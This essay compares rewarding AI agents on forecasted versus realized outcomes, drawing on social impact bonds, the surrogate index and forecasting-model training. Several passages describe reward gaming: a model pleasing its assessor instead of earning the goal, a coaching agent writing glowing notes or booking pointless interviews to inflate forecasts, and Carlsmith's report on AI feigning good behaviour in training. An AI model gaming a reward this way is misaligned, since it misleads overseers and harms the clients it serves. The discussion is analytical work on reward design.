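# Rewarding AI agents on forecasted rather than realized outcomes

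## Late outcomes and the ways to reward an agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. It sends messages, looks things up, runs code, and chooses its next step based on the results. The outcomes people want from it often arrive long after its work is over. A job coach has done well if the client still has a job two years later, and a research plan was good if the work it started led to useful results. People can wait for such an outcome and reward the agent for what happened (the realized outcome), or they can estimate the outcome beforehand and reward the agent based on the estimate (the forecasted outcome). Governments face a similar choice in contracts that pay for social results instead of services.

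### What a reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a person or program gives the attempt a numerical score, the reward. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode. A training algorithm then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to take each action in a given situation. In one common scheme, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to behave in the ways that brought high rewards. This can happen without the model wanting the reward or having any notion of it.

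A training round can't finish until its rewards are known. For a mathematics problem, that takes seconds. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year. He argues that "there isn't enough time" to let the model act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat this many times.

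Rough arithmetic supports his claim. Run one after another, a thousand rounds of ten-minute episodes take about a week, while a thousand rounds of year-long episodes take a thousand years. Running many copies of the model in parallel gives better evidence in each round, but the rounds must still happen in sequence, because each one needs attempts by the model as the previous round left it. Old records can help a little, since a developer who has files on past cases already knows how they ended and can train on them without waiting. But those files cover what earlier staff or software did, and a new model will try other things.

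In practice, delays cause trouble well before they reach a year. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, already calls reinforcement learning on whole tasks infeasible when one task can take more than 12 hours. It caps the time allowed, raises the cap in stages, cuts long attempts into pieces, and uses a second model to score the agent's code against a rubric. This helps when tasks take hours, but raising the cap towards two years would bring back the problem of long waits. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers will not train on one-year runs and may go to "a week or a month at most". This is a guess, though he is well placed to make it.

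Waiting for the outcome would not be enough either. Suppose a coach exchanges several hundred messages with a client and the developer learns, two years on, a single yes or no. That is at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which messages helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that an algorithm that spreads one final reward evenly over dozens of actions will systematically credit and blame steps that had nothing to do with the result. Even without a long delay, reinforcement learning provides little information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the move from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

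Identifying which actions led to a failure can recover some of the loss. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole attempt, picks out the actions that contributed to the failure and corrects only those. On two benchmarks, this beat giving feedback at every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average. But the method needs a finished attempt, so it doesn't shorten the wait for a result.

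Carlsmith describes two ways to build an agent that pursues a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome during training. Developers might assemble the agent out of trained parts and never train the whole directly on the goal. Or they might keep the episodes short and reward the model on their own assessment of whether its behaviour so far is leading towards the profit they want, along with whatever real results arrive in time. He is unsure that the second would work. The model may learn to please the assessor instead of earning the profit. The assessor may also see that a company is on course for a good third year but miss the harm it will have done to others by then, which a reward computed after three years could take into account. An assessor who judged well enough and was hard enough to manipulate would remove the first worry, because the model would do at least as well by trying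 to earn the profit. Much of the dispute over using forecasts as rewards is about how close real assessors come to this standard.

### Paying a firm and training a model

"Reward" can mean money paid to the firm that runs the agent or the number used to train the model, and delay causes different problems in each case. A firm can wait for its money if it has savings or a lender. It can promise to return a payment, and a court can enforce the promise. It can also plan ahead, so a payment due in two years gives it a reason to do good work today.

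None of this carries over automatically to the model. A training reward works by changing the model's weights, so one that arrives in two years doesn't affect its behaviour in the meantime, unless the model happens to act in anticipation of it. By then, the firm will probably have replaced the model. Developers also can't take back a training reward. If they find out that a reward was too high, they can only train again, with a corrected reward, on a model that the first one has already changed.

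The two kinds of reward can also depend on different outcomes within one arrangement. A city may pay only for jobs that people hold after two years, while the firm trains its model on interviews attended because it needs something to train on. So an argument for basing payment on late outcomes doesn't by itself justify basing training on them, and a good forecast might be acceptable for one purpose but not the other.

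### Outcome contracts and social impact bonds

An outcome contract pays a provider for results instead of for work done. The Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at the University of Oxford, classes such contracts as "payment by results" and notes that all or part of the payment may depend on the outcome. The parties have to agree on the outcome, the measure and the target, which are easily confused. In an example from the Lab's measurement guide, the outcome is that a young person is in employment, the measure is the employer's confirmation, and the target that triggers payment is continuous work of at least 16 hours a week for a defined period.

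The provider's difficulty is that wages and rent fall due long before the outcome does. Non-profit providers have small budgets and little capacity to bear risk, so under a plain outcome contract the government usually has to pay something up front, as Tortorice, Bloom and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Social Impact Bonds*, observe. A social impact bond brings in an investor to fill the gap. It runs roughly like this:

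1. A commissioner, usually a government body, chooses the group of people to help, the outcome, the way to measure it and the price of success.
2. Investors put up the money for the service. An intermediary often finds them, negotiates the terms and passes the money on.
3. A provider, typically a non-profit, delivers the service and chooses its own methods. Kohli, Besharov and Costa, in *Defining Terms in a Social Impact Bond Agreement*, want the contract to forbid the government from controlling the strategy or the daily work.
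4. An evaluator measures the outcome, in many projects against a comparison group, to separate the effect of the service from what would have happened without it (the baseline). Sometimes a separate validator checks the evaluator's findings.
5. If the result reaches the target, the commissioner repays the investors, usually with a return. If it falls short, the investors lose some or all of their money.

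The name "social impact bond" is misleading, because an ordinary bond promises a return regardless of results. In the United States the usual term is "pay for success", and the British government has preferred "social outcomes partnership" since 2023. The first social impact bond began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England, and the Government Outcomes Lab now counts at least 42 countries that have used them.

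The investor bears most of the risk. Tortorice and colleagues note that the provider's pay typically does not depend on the outcome, so these bonds are limited evidence about incentives for whoever does the work. But the parties can divide the risk differently. GAO's *Pay for Success* (2015), a review of ten projects by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a Massachusetts scheme for young men at high risk of prison. The provider, a non-profit called Roca, deferred part of its fees and would recover them only if the programme reached its target. In a New York project, a guarantee protected about a tenth of the investors' capital.

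A social impact bond funds a provider on the basis of a forecast. An investor who expects a programme to work pays for it now, and the government pays later based on the realized outcome. Unlike most forecasters, the investor has money at stake. In the economic model of Tortorice and colleagues, such a bond makes projects possible that ordinary borrowing would not when the government is more pessimistic about success than the investor is, or when it particularly dislikes paying for failures.

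Some contracts also pay directly for early signals. Massachusetts agreed to pay for lower incarceration, higher employment, and each participant who met Roca's staff nine or more times in a quarter to discuss readiness for work. It first paid for the meetings in May 2015, according to GAO, while the first payments for employment and incarceration were not due until the autumn of 2017. The Government Outcomes Lab calls such intermediate results "lead" or "progression" outcomes and accepts that they may be necessary when the primary outcome is slow. It warns in its guide that if the early payment is large, the provider may not invest in helping people reach the primary outcome.

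### An AI job coach

In an invented case, a city's employment office hires a firm whose AI agent coaches unemployed people. The agent helps with applications, rehearses interviews, suggests vacancies and checks in every few days. The office wants these people to be in work 24 months (104 weeks) after they start. At week 6 it knows how many coaching sessions and interviews each person has attended and how many applications have gone out, but none of these measures employment. Real contracts for employment programmes tend to reward earlier outcomes. The Government Outcomes Lab's sample schedule has a payment for joining the programme, another for 13 weeks in full-time work and a last one for 26 weeks.

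Let Y be 1 if a client is in work at month 24 and 0 if not. Let S stand for the early signals at week 6, and X for what the office knew at the start, such as the client's age and time out of work. A forecast from past cases is the expected value of Y given S and X, written E[Y | S, X]. Statisticians call this the surrogate index, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that must hold before anyone can use it to estimate a long-term effect. Because Y is either 0 or 1, the index is the probability that the client will be in work at month 24. Suppose one client's index is 0.55 in week 6, and similar people without a coach have a 0.40 chance of being in work at month 24. If the forecast is right, the agent's contribution is 0.15. Rewarding the whole 0.55 would also pay the firm for enrolling people with good prospects, a practice known as cream-skimming.

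The agent and the forecaster need different rewards, even if the same firm supplies both. The agent's reward rises with the forecast. A forecaster rewarded the same way would put every client at 1.00, so it must be rewarded for accuracy instead. One standard way is to give it a penalty equal to the squared error, (p − Y)², where p is the probability it stated and Y is 1 if the client is in work and 0 if not. If the client's true chance is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting its honest estimate of q. For the client at 0.55, the penalty is about 0.20 if she turns out to be in work and about 0.30 if she does not.

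But nobody can compute that charge until month 24, so the forecaster has the delay problem too. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun suggests dividing the forecaster's long wait for its reward into shorter ones. At each date, the forecaster predicts what it will say at the next date, and it earns its reward when that date comes. Only the last forecast is scored against the actual outcome. Arun expects the forecasts to become much less reliable if a developer also trains another system to push them up. In the coaching case, that other system is the agent.

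People disagree about what the agent, or the firm behind it, should get at week 6. The strictest view is that it should get nothing until month 24, when the reward would depend only on what the evaluator finds. Others would base the reward on a statistical forecast from the early signals. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes technology companies judging product changes this way, by predicting the long-run outcome from short-term metrics. A third group would rely on an overseer's judgement. In the version of this that *MONA* (2025) proposes for AI training, the agent learns only from the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's estimate of how far that action improved future prospects. The fourth proposal is to give a provisional reward at week 6, based on the forecast, and correct it at month 24, once the office knows who is in work.

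## The case for rewarding only outcomes that have happened

In week 6 the employment office can forecast whether a client will be in work at month 24, but only from what it knows in week 6. At month 24 it finds out whether the client is in work. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give this new information as a reason to train AI systems on real outcomes, which come from outside any model. They argue that when one language model judges another's work, it reviews information the first model already had, and the judge's biases can pass into the reward.

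Outcomes are also harder to inflate than forecasts. A coaching agent might raise an overseer's forecast by writing glowing notes about a client's motivation, but the notes wouldn't get the client a job two years later. The firm could still forge an employer's letter, so someone independent has to verify the outcome. But checking that a person has a job is much easier than checking that her prospects have improved.

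Supporters of outcome contracts add two more arguments. If the office pays only for jobs, it doesn't have to prescribe the number or content of coaching sessions, and the provider can drop a method that isn't working. And if the programme fails, the office keeps its money. Anderson and Phillips (2015), in *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*, make this last point about a failed programme at New York's Rikers Island jail: "New Yorkers didn't spend a penny on the program." They worked for Bloomberg Philanthropies and Goldman Sachs, which had put up the money. The argument about risk applies to paying a firm but not to training a model, because a model has no money to lose.

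### What three bonds paid for

The One Service offered 12 months of optional help to people leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of up to a year. Investors were to put £5 million into work with three groups of 1,000 prisoners over seven years. The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* sets out the terms. The ministry would pay if reconvictions in the year after release fell by 7.5% across the whole pilot, measured against similar prisoners leaving other prisons. It would pay early if reconvictions in any one group fell by 10%. The higher threshold for a single group makes sense because chance affects the average of a small group more.

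The first group had 142 reconvictions per 100 prisoners, against 155 in the comparison group, Next City reported. That is a reduction of 8.4%, and the second group's was 9.7%. Neither reached the 10% needed for early payment, but the combined reduction of 9.0% met the main target. Investors got all their money back plus 3% a year, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017). Outsiders can't work out the price of each avoided reconviction, because the total cost was secret under the contract. Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017) adds only that the scheme did not use all of the £5 million.

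Nobody assigned prisoners to Peterborough at random, and people leaving it already differed from those leaving other prisons before the pilot began. Partly for that reason, the Ministry of Justice commissioned a review. The reviewers found no clearly better way to match prisoners, but they changed the rule for who counted as a Peterborough case in the second group. The criminal justice blogger Russell Webster also points out in *Peterborough Prison PbR scheme cuts reoffending by 9%* (2017) that the comparison prisoners had received no resettlement help. The result is therefore decent evidence that intensive help works better than no help.

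The Rikers Island programme failed, and it supports the case for waiting for outcomes better than Peterborough does. From 2012, New York City offered 16- to 18-year-olds in the jail a form of cognitive behavioural therapy with 12 steps. A review pooling earlier studies had found that the therapy had a small but significant effect on reoffending, although one randomized trial with young offenders had found none. Goldman Sachs agreed to lend $9.6 million, which the city would repay only if the programme cut the days that participants spent back in jail over the following year by at least 10%.

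Parsons, Weiss and Wei (2016), in *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*, first tried to assign housing units at random. They gave up because the jail kept moving people, and about 40% of the adolescents they followed left their assigned unit. They instead compared the adolescents of 2013 with a matched group from 2006 to 2010, which had averaged 32.8 days back in jail. The figure for 19-year-olds, who could not take the course, had risen by 8% between the two periods, so the evaluators raised the baseline to 35.4 days. The 2013 group averaged 37.2 days, which was 5.1% worse than the adjusted baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

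The early signals looked respectable. Of the 1,470 adolescents in the study, 85% attended at least one session, and just over half of those reached one of the programme's main milestones. A contract that paid for attendance, as the Massachusetts one partly did, would have paid out, but under this one the city paid nothing. The programme closed in August 2015. According to Gov1's *Evaluating the Benefits of Social Impact Bonds*, Goldman had used an option to cancel a year early once preliminary results came in.

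But the bank did not bear most of the risk. Anderson and Phillips report that Goldman had invested $7.2 million by then, of which a Bloomberg Philanthropies grant covered $6 million and Goldman lost $1.2 million. No contract could give the adolescents back the chance of a programme that worked, either. Even this contract relied partly on forecasts, because the city was to repay the loan out of "actual and projected cost savings", as Olson and Phillips write in *Rikers Island*.

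Educate Girls, a charity in rural Rajasthan, shows how wrong an interim forecast can be. Its contract was a development impact bond, in which a donor rather than a government pays for results. The UBS Optimus Foundation put up $270,000. Four-fifths of the payment depended on test scores in Hindi, mathematics and English, and the rest on enrolling girls who were out of school. IDinsight's *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond Final Evaluation Report* (2018) describes a randomized trial covering 332 schools in 282 villages. The target was to gain 5,592 more "learning levels" in total than the control villages, where one level is a step such as moving from reading words to reading a paragraph.

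Pupils in the programme gained 1,461 extra levels in the first year and 1,434 in the second, which together made 52% of the target. At that rate, they would have reached about 78% of the target by the end of the third year. Instead, they gained 6,045 levels that year, bringing the total to 8,940, or 160% of the target, and the donor repaid the foundation with a 15% return.

The forecast would have failed partly because the charity saw the same interim figures and acted on them. It added sessions, grouped children by what they could already do, and visited persistent absentees at home, according to Brookings' *World's first development impact bond for education shows successful achievement of outcomes*. A forecaster who knew about these plans would have predicted more than 78%, though probably not close to 160%. The interim figures therefore helped the charity improve its work but would have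 been a poor basis for payment.

The result has some weaknesses. The partners had lowered the learning target from 6,664 levels during the first year, although the charity would have beaten the original target too. Enrolment reached 92% of eligible girls against a target of 79%, but there was no control group for comparison. Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development told Devex that the learning gains were solid but "hardly unprecedented for a pilot".

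All three contracts kept the wait manageable by using an outcome that could be measured fairly soon. Two counted reoffending in the first 12 months after release, and the third used a test that pupils sat before the last school year had ended. People wanted an end to reoffending and a lasting education. The "realized outcome" in a contract is often an early signal of a later outcome, so requiring a realized outcome only determines which signal to wait for.

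### Do the bonds improve outcomes?

These evaluations tested services. None compared a bond with a grant for the same work, and Brookings said in its commentary on Educate Girls that the field still lacked rigorous evidence of that kind. Clarke and FitzGerald began a systematic review of economic evaluations of health bonds in 2018 and found 11. None concerned a bond that had launched, and several were written by organisations involved in proposing or running bonds.

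The most recent British evidence comes from the Life Chances Fund, which supported 29 projects between 2016 and 2025. Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi (2026) summarize the Government Outcomes Lab's evaluation in *Transforming Public Services*. The best comparison is from Kirklees in northern England, where the council moved its support for vulnerable adults from a fee-for-service contract to an outcome contract. Clients under the new contract were 5 percentage points more likely to be in work than matched clients under the old one in the first year afterwards, and 6 points more likely in the second. They also earned a few hundred pounds more a year, but that difference was not statistically significant.

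When the contract changed, staff also began to build support around each person's strengths and ambitions, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from that new approach. A defender of outcome contracts can reply that their purpose is to free staff to make such changes, but the council could have asked for the same service and paid a fee for it, which nobody tested.

The Lab had also hoped to compare five mental-health employment projects with similar services on ordinary funding, but it could not get the data, so it looked at the size of the payments instead. Each extra £1,000 paid for an outcome was associated with a roughly 20% higher likelihood of achieving it. The evaluators want more data before anyone uses this result for prediction. Their interviews suggest that the payments worked mainly by prompting an intermediary to encourage the providers and give them practical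 help.

The freedom to choose methods has a mixed record as well. Educate Girls clearly used it, but the mental-health projects had to follow a prescribed model of support. Civil Society's *Peterborough SIB did not foster innovation, evaluation finds* reports that the research organisation RAND Europe judged the Peterborough pilot a success but found that it had not necessarily fostered innovation.

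Risk transfer fares worse. When the Lab asked 83 people from the Life Chances projects to rank eight possible accomplishments, commissioners put it seventh and providers put it last. The sums involved may explain this. The *Life Chances Fund final report* (2026), from the UK's culture department (DCMS), records £27.4 million of private investment against £125.8 million of outcome payments. Payments received during the projects must have funded much of the work, with investors covering only the gap. The median completed project returned £1.04 for each pound invested.

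According to the same report, the 18 completed projects reached 87% of their main targets on average. This is weak evidence of effectiveness, because each project picked its own main outcome and measured it against its own best-case target, with no estimate of what would have happened anyway. A bond can pay out without such an estimate, as a preschool bond in Utah did. On this record, outcome contracts are a good way to avoid paying for failure and, if there is a comparison group, to detect it, but it is still mostly unknown whether they improve services.

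### Training AI on events that have happened

In AI, the clearest successes with realized outcomes come from training models to forecast news events. Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by using events that were already over. Their method has four steps:

1. They freeze a collection of news articles at some date and generate yes-or-no questions about what happens next.
2. The model being trained sees only material from before that date. It reasons and then states a probability, p.
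3. A second, fixed model reads later news and decides whether the event happened (y = 1) or not (y = 0). It never sees the forecast.
4. The reward is y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

The model answers each question four times, and training favours the answers that score above the average of the four. Suppose the answers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens. The rewards are −0.92, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.11, and their average is −0.56. Training then makes the reasoning behind 0.6 slightly more likely and the reasoning behind 0.9 much more likely.

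After training on 5,120 questions, a model with 32 billion parameters made better forecasts on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, it did barely better than answering 0.5 to every question, which scores 0.25. A model seven times its size that hadn't received this training had a worse Brier score, 0.211. The trained model's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, also fell, from 0.218 to 0.104.

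*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model only after the outcome is known, which takes about a day. At 20:00 the system gives the model up to 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and states a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt, including the searches. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up what happened, gives each stored attempt a reward of −(p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is the outcome, and updates the model. The researchers trained three small models this way for eight days and tested every version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. Some of that improvement may come from better use of other people's forecasts, since the models could look up prediction market odds.

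Both projects train forecasters, but neither trains an agent whose actions affect what it forecasts. A forecast about an election doesn't change the result, so one recorded result can be used to score any number of forecasts, including those of a model that didn't exist at the time. A job coach's advice is supposed to change the result, so if old files show that a client got no job after generic advice, they don't show what would have happened had the agent suggested retraining. The results are encouraging for training a model to forecast employment at month 24, but they leave open whether a coach can learn the same way.

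### What waiting costs

*FutureWorld* runs eight rounds of training in eight days. If each round had to wait 24 months for its outcomes, the eight rounds would take 16 years. The employment office could enrol new clients every day and, after the first two years, receive outcomes every day, but each would reflect advice from a two-year-old version of the model. Developers could instead simulate the clients' next two years, but the reward would then depend on the simulator's estimate rather than on what happened.

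Single outcomes are also noisy. In the example with four forecasts, suppose the event really had an even chance. Training then gave the most reward to a poor forecast, 0.9. Had the event not happened, training would have discouraged that forecast more than twice as strongly, so the luck averages out over many questions. A forecaster can practise on thousands of questions, but a coach would need thousands of clients to do the same. By a standard calculation, showing that coaching raises the chance of work from 0.40 to 0.55 takes about 170 people with a coach and 170 without. Telling apart two versions of the agent whose clients have chances of 0.50 and 0.55 takes about 1,560 people for each version. The office needs the first comparison to decide whether to pay the firm, while training depends on repeated comparisons more like the second.

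In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) think that noise and delay justify abandoning outcome rewards, even for forecasters. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with errors of reasoning or evidence picked the right outcome about as often as those without. So they trained a model on scores that a second model gave its research and reasoning without seeing the outcome. Training improved the model's Brier score on one public benchmark from 0.198 to 0.151, and it beat much larger models.

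This is a serious result, but it isn't a direct comparison, because no matching model was trained on outcomes. The model also had a new way of condensing its notes, and without it, one of the two training methods barely changed the benchmark score (0.198 to 0.197). If errors don't make forecasts less accurate, they may not have been very important, but thirty questions are too few to tell.

Some outcomes never become available in usable form. Over five days, Han and colleagues found no retrievable answer for 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time. Their system discards these questions, a waste they regret. This may also bias the training, because the missing outcomes include those of postponed and cancelled events, so the model gets little practice with delays and cancellations. The problem would be worse for the employment office. The clients it can't trace after two years probably include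 many whose lives have gone badly, and an agent that learned only from the others would overestimate how good its advice is.

Financing the work during the wait costs money too. At Educate Girls, a 15% annual return on $270,000 comes to about $140,000 if the whole sum is invested for three years. The 3% a year at Peterborough was far cheaper, but Russell Webster estimates that arranging the deal cost about another £250,000. He likes payment by results but asks why the ministry didn't contract directly with the charity that led the work.

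Peterborough also shows that a commissioner may change policy before the results are in. The bond began in 2010. In July 2014, a month before the ministry published the first group's results, the third group started on an ordinary fee-for-service arrangement because the government was introducing supervision for all short-sentence prisoners nationwide. That reform duplicated the service and removed the comparison group. The final figures came out in July 2017, about a year late by Webster's account. By then, probation inspectors had concluded that the resettlement help under the national reform was making no difference.

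## The case for rewarding a statistical forecast from early signals

An employment office that can't wait 24 months for a result may have files on earlier clients whose results it knows. The files show how often people with a particular background and record over the first six weeks were in work two years later. In week 6, the office can apply those rates to its current clients and reward the coaching agent for the predicted jobs.

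With a forecast from early signals, the reward arrives in weeks, so a developer can run many rounds of training. The forecast also has a firmer basis than an ordinary early target, such as a fixed reward for each job interview, because past outcomes determine how much each signal counts. If interviews did little to predict later employment, they would add little to the reward. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out this method and the conditions under which it works.

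### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of records. The current records show whether each person had the agent's help (W = 1) or not (W = 0), their background X and their early signals S, but not yet the late outcome Y. The past records show X, S and Y, and they needn't show who had help. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the past records to estimate the surrogate index, E[Y | S, X].
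2. Work out this number for every current client, both those with the agent and those without.
3. Subtract the average for people without the agent from the average for people with it. The difference is the forecasted effect of the agent.

The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. Below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Here Y(1) and S(1) are a person's results with the agent, and Y(0) and S(0) are the results without it. Among people with the same background, getting the agent must have nothing to do with how they would fare either way. Random assignment guarantees this.
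- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X. Once the office knows a client's background and early signals, learning whether she had the agent must not change its estimate of her later outcome. In practice, the agent must affect Y only through S, and no hidden factor may influence both S and Y.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P marks whether a person comes from the current or the past records. The same signals and background must go with the same chance of work in both.

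The past records must also include people with signals like those of the current clients. Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, and the office can't test it in week 6, because neither set of records contains both W and Y.

Suppose the only early signal is whether a client has had at least three interviews by week 6. In past records, 60% of clients who reached that mark were in work at month 24, against 30% of the rest. The office randomly assigns 300 clients to use the agent and 300 to go without it. By week 6, 250 of the coached clients have had at least three interviews, compared with 100 of the others. The index predicts that 250 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3 = 165 of the coached clients (55%) will be in work at month 24, and 100 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.3 = 120 of the others (40%), so the agent's forecasted effect is 15 percentage points.

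If the agent got the extra 150 people their interviews by preparing them well and finding them suitable vacancies, they may have the same 60% chance of being in work as past clients with three interviews. If so, surrogacy holds, and at month 24 the office finds about 165 coached clients in work, as forecasted.

But the agent might instead have booked interviews with any employer willing to hold one. The extra 150 people then interview for jobs they can't get, so their chance of work stays at 30%. About 120 coached clients are in work at month 24, the same as without the agent. The forecast in week 6 was still 165, so the firm was rewarded for 45 extra jobs that clients never got. Among clients with three interviews, only 42% of the coached are in work, against 60% of the uncoached, which violates surrogacy. Comparability fails too, since nobody in the past records had interviews of this kind.

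Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without interesting anyone in the product. They recommend using several signals together. Measuring time spent on the seller's website would expose much of the clickbait problem, and counting invitations to a second interview might do the same for the coach. The index can also score an agent too low. An agent that persuades a client to retrain may leave her with no interviews by week 6 but a much better job by month 24.

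When surrogacy holds, the index requires far fewer clients as well as less time. Using realized outcomes, it took about 1,560 clients per version to tell apart two versions of the agent whose clients have chances of 0.50 and 0.55. With the index in this example, the same calculation gives about 100 per version, provided that the 60% and 30% rates are exactly right. The number is smaller because the index leaves out the luck that affects clients between week 6 and month 24.

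### How accurate the forecasts have been

The closest real case to the job coach is GAIN (Greater Avenues for Independence), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside County compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who were not eligible for the extra help. Over the next nine years, participants' average employment rate was 6.4 percentage points higher.

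Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside outcomes and tried to forecast them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. They estimated the index using data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. For comparison, they calculated a second forecast by assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

| Quarters of early data | Forecast from the index (points) | Forecast if the early effect lasted (points) |
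|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the true value of 6.4. The simpler forecast was nearly double the true value because, unlike the index, it did not allow for the programme's effect fading.

This result is impressive, but the index used six quarters of data, including data on employment itself, and those 18 months make up a sixth of the nine-year outcome. The employment office wants a forecast at week 6, about halfway through the first quarter. Even with a full quarter of data, the index captured only 1.1 of the 6.4 points, so a coach rewarded on it would have received less than a fifth of the credit it deserved.

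Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters was enough because they had the nine-year results. In a new programme, nobody would know how long to wait, so the researchers propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials. The full data also let them test the assumptions. At six quarters, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability failed by a small, statistically significant margin. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the data alone could not have shown whether the programme helped or harmed.

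In a broader test on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics, the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and changing the statistical method didn't remove the error. One likely cause is that the index leaves out any benefit that comes through something nobody measured. A government deciding whether to fund a programme can treat such a forecast as cautious, but in training, the same error would steer an agent towards the kinds of help that show up early. There was also no evidence that the error shrank when the model predicted outcomes better in the past data, so an office can't validate its index just by checking it against old files.

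Technology companies can check forecasts against many more trials, because they constantly run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 such tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 changed versions. It compared forecasts based on the first 14 days with results measured over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

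That figure makes the index look better than it is, since about 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, and a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right about those. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day data. They included 65% of all the changes that passed, and none that were measurably harmful. To make up for the good changes it missed, Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests, but two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. For a company that can run the extra tests, the forecast is probably the better choice.

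According to *Evaluating for the long term*, reversals, in which a change helps at first and harms later, are rare in the industry, but they occur in cases much like the careless job coach. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from dropping the rules against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

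The same experts distrust indices learned from ordinary records. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the records exaggerate what a company would gain by increasing this week's use. Records of job seekers have the same problem, because motivated people attend more interviews and would find work sooner anyway. The experts therefore prefer to learn the index from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a metric that Netflix built this way. Netflix compared it with its old metric on data from 123 tests and has since computed it for 257 tests. But few employment offices have even one long experiment to learn from.

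### When the agent keeps working after the forecast

The standard method suits a treatment that ends before the early signals are measured. A job coach keeps giving advice after week 6, and its later advice also affects the outcome. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two policies (rules for choosing actions) that behave identically until the last step, when one earns 100 and the other earns nothing. No one can distinguish them from a forecast made before the last step.

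They propose a weaker assumption called soft surrogacy. Let τ be everything observed up to step h, and let G be the total reward from step h to the end. Soft surrogacy means that E[G | τ] is the same under the new policy as under the old one that produced the past data. For the office, this means that after the first six weeks, clients under the new agent must do as well on average as clients with similar first six weeks did under their earlier coaches.

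Nam and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind in computer simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment. After watching 10% of the treatment period, they could reliably tell whether a new policy would beat the old one. They checked this against the simulators' full results, not patients, and did not train the policies on the forecasts. An agent whose only reward comes at week 6 has no incentive to coach well afterwards, so the office would have to keep updating the forecast and rewarding the agent for changes in it.

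### Forecasts as rewards in working systems

Spotify already updates its forecasts in this way. Its podcast recommender is designed to promote lasting listening, measured by the number of days a user plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. An earlier version scored each show by multiplying the chance that a user would try it by the expected number of listening days if they did. A show with a 10% chance of being tried and four expected listening days scored 0.4, while one with a 20% chance and 1.5 expected days scored 0.3. But expected listening days could be estimated only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, so every new show got the same default estimate.

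*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) replaces the default with a forecast. Its system is a bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. It starts from the listening patterns of past shows and updates its forecast for a new show each day based on whether listeners return. In simulations on Spotify data, it did almost as well as a hypothetical system that saw the 60-day result immediately. It lost most of its advantage without what it had learned from past shows.

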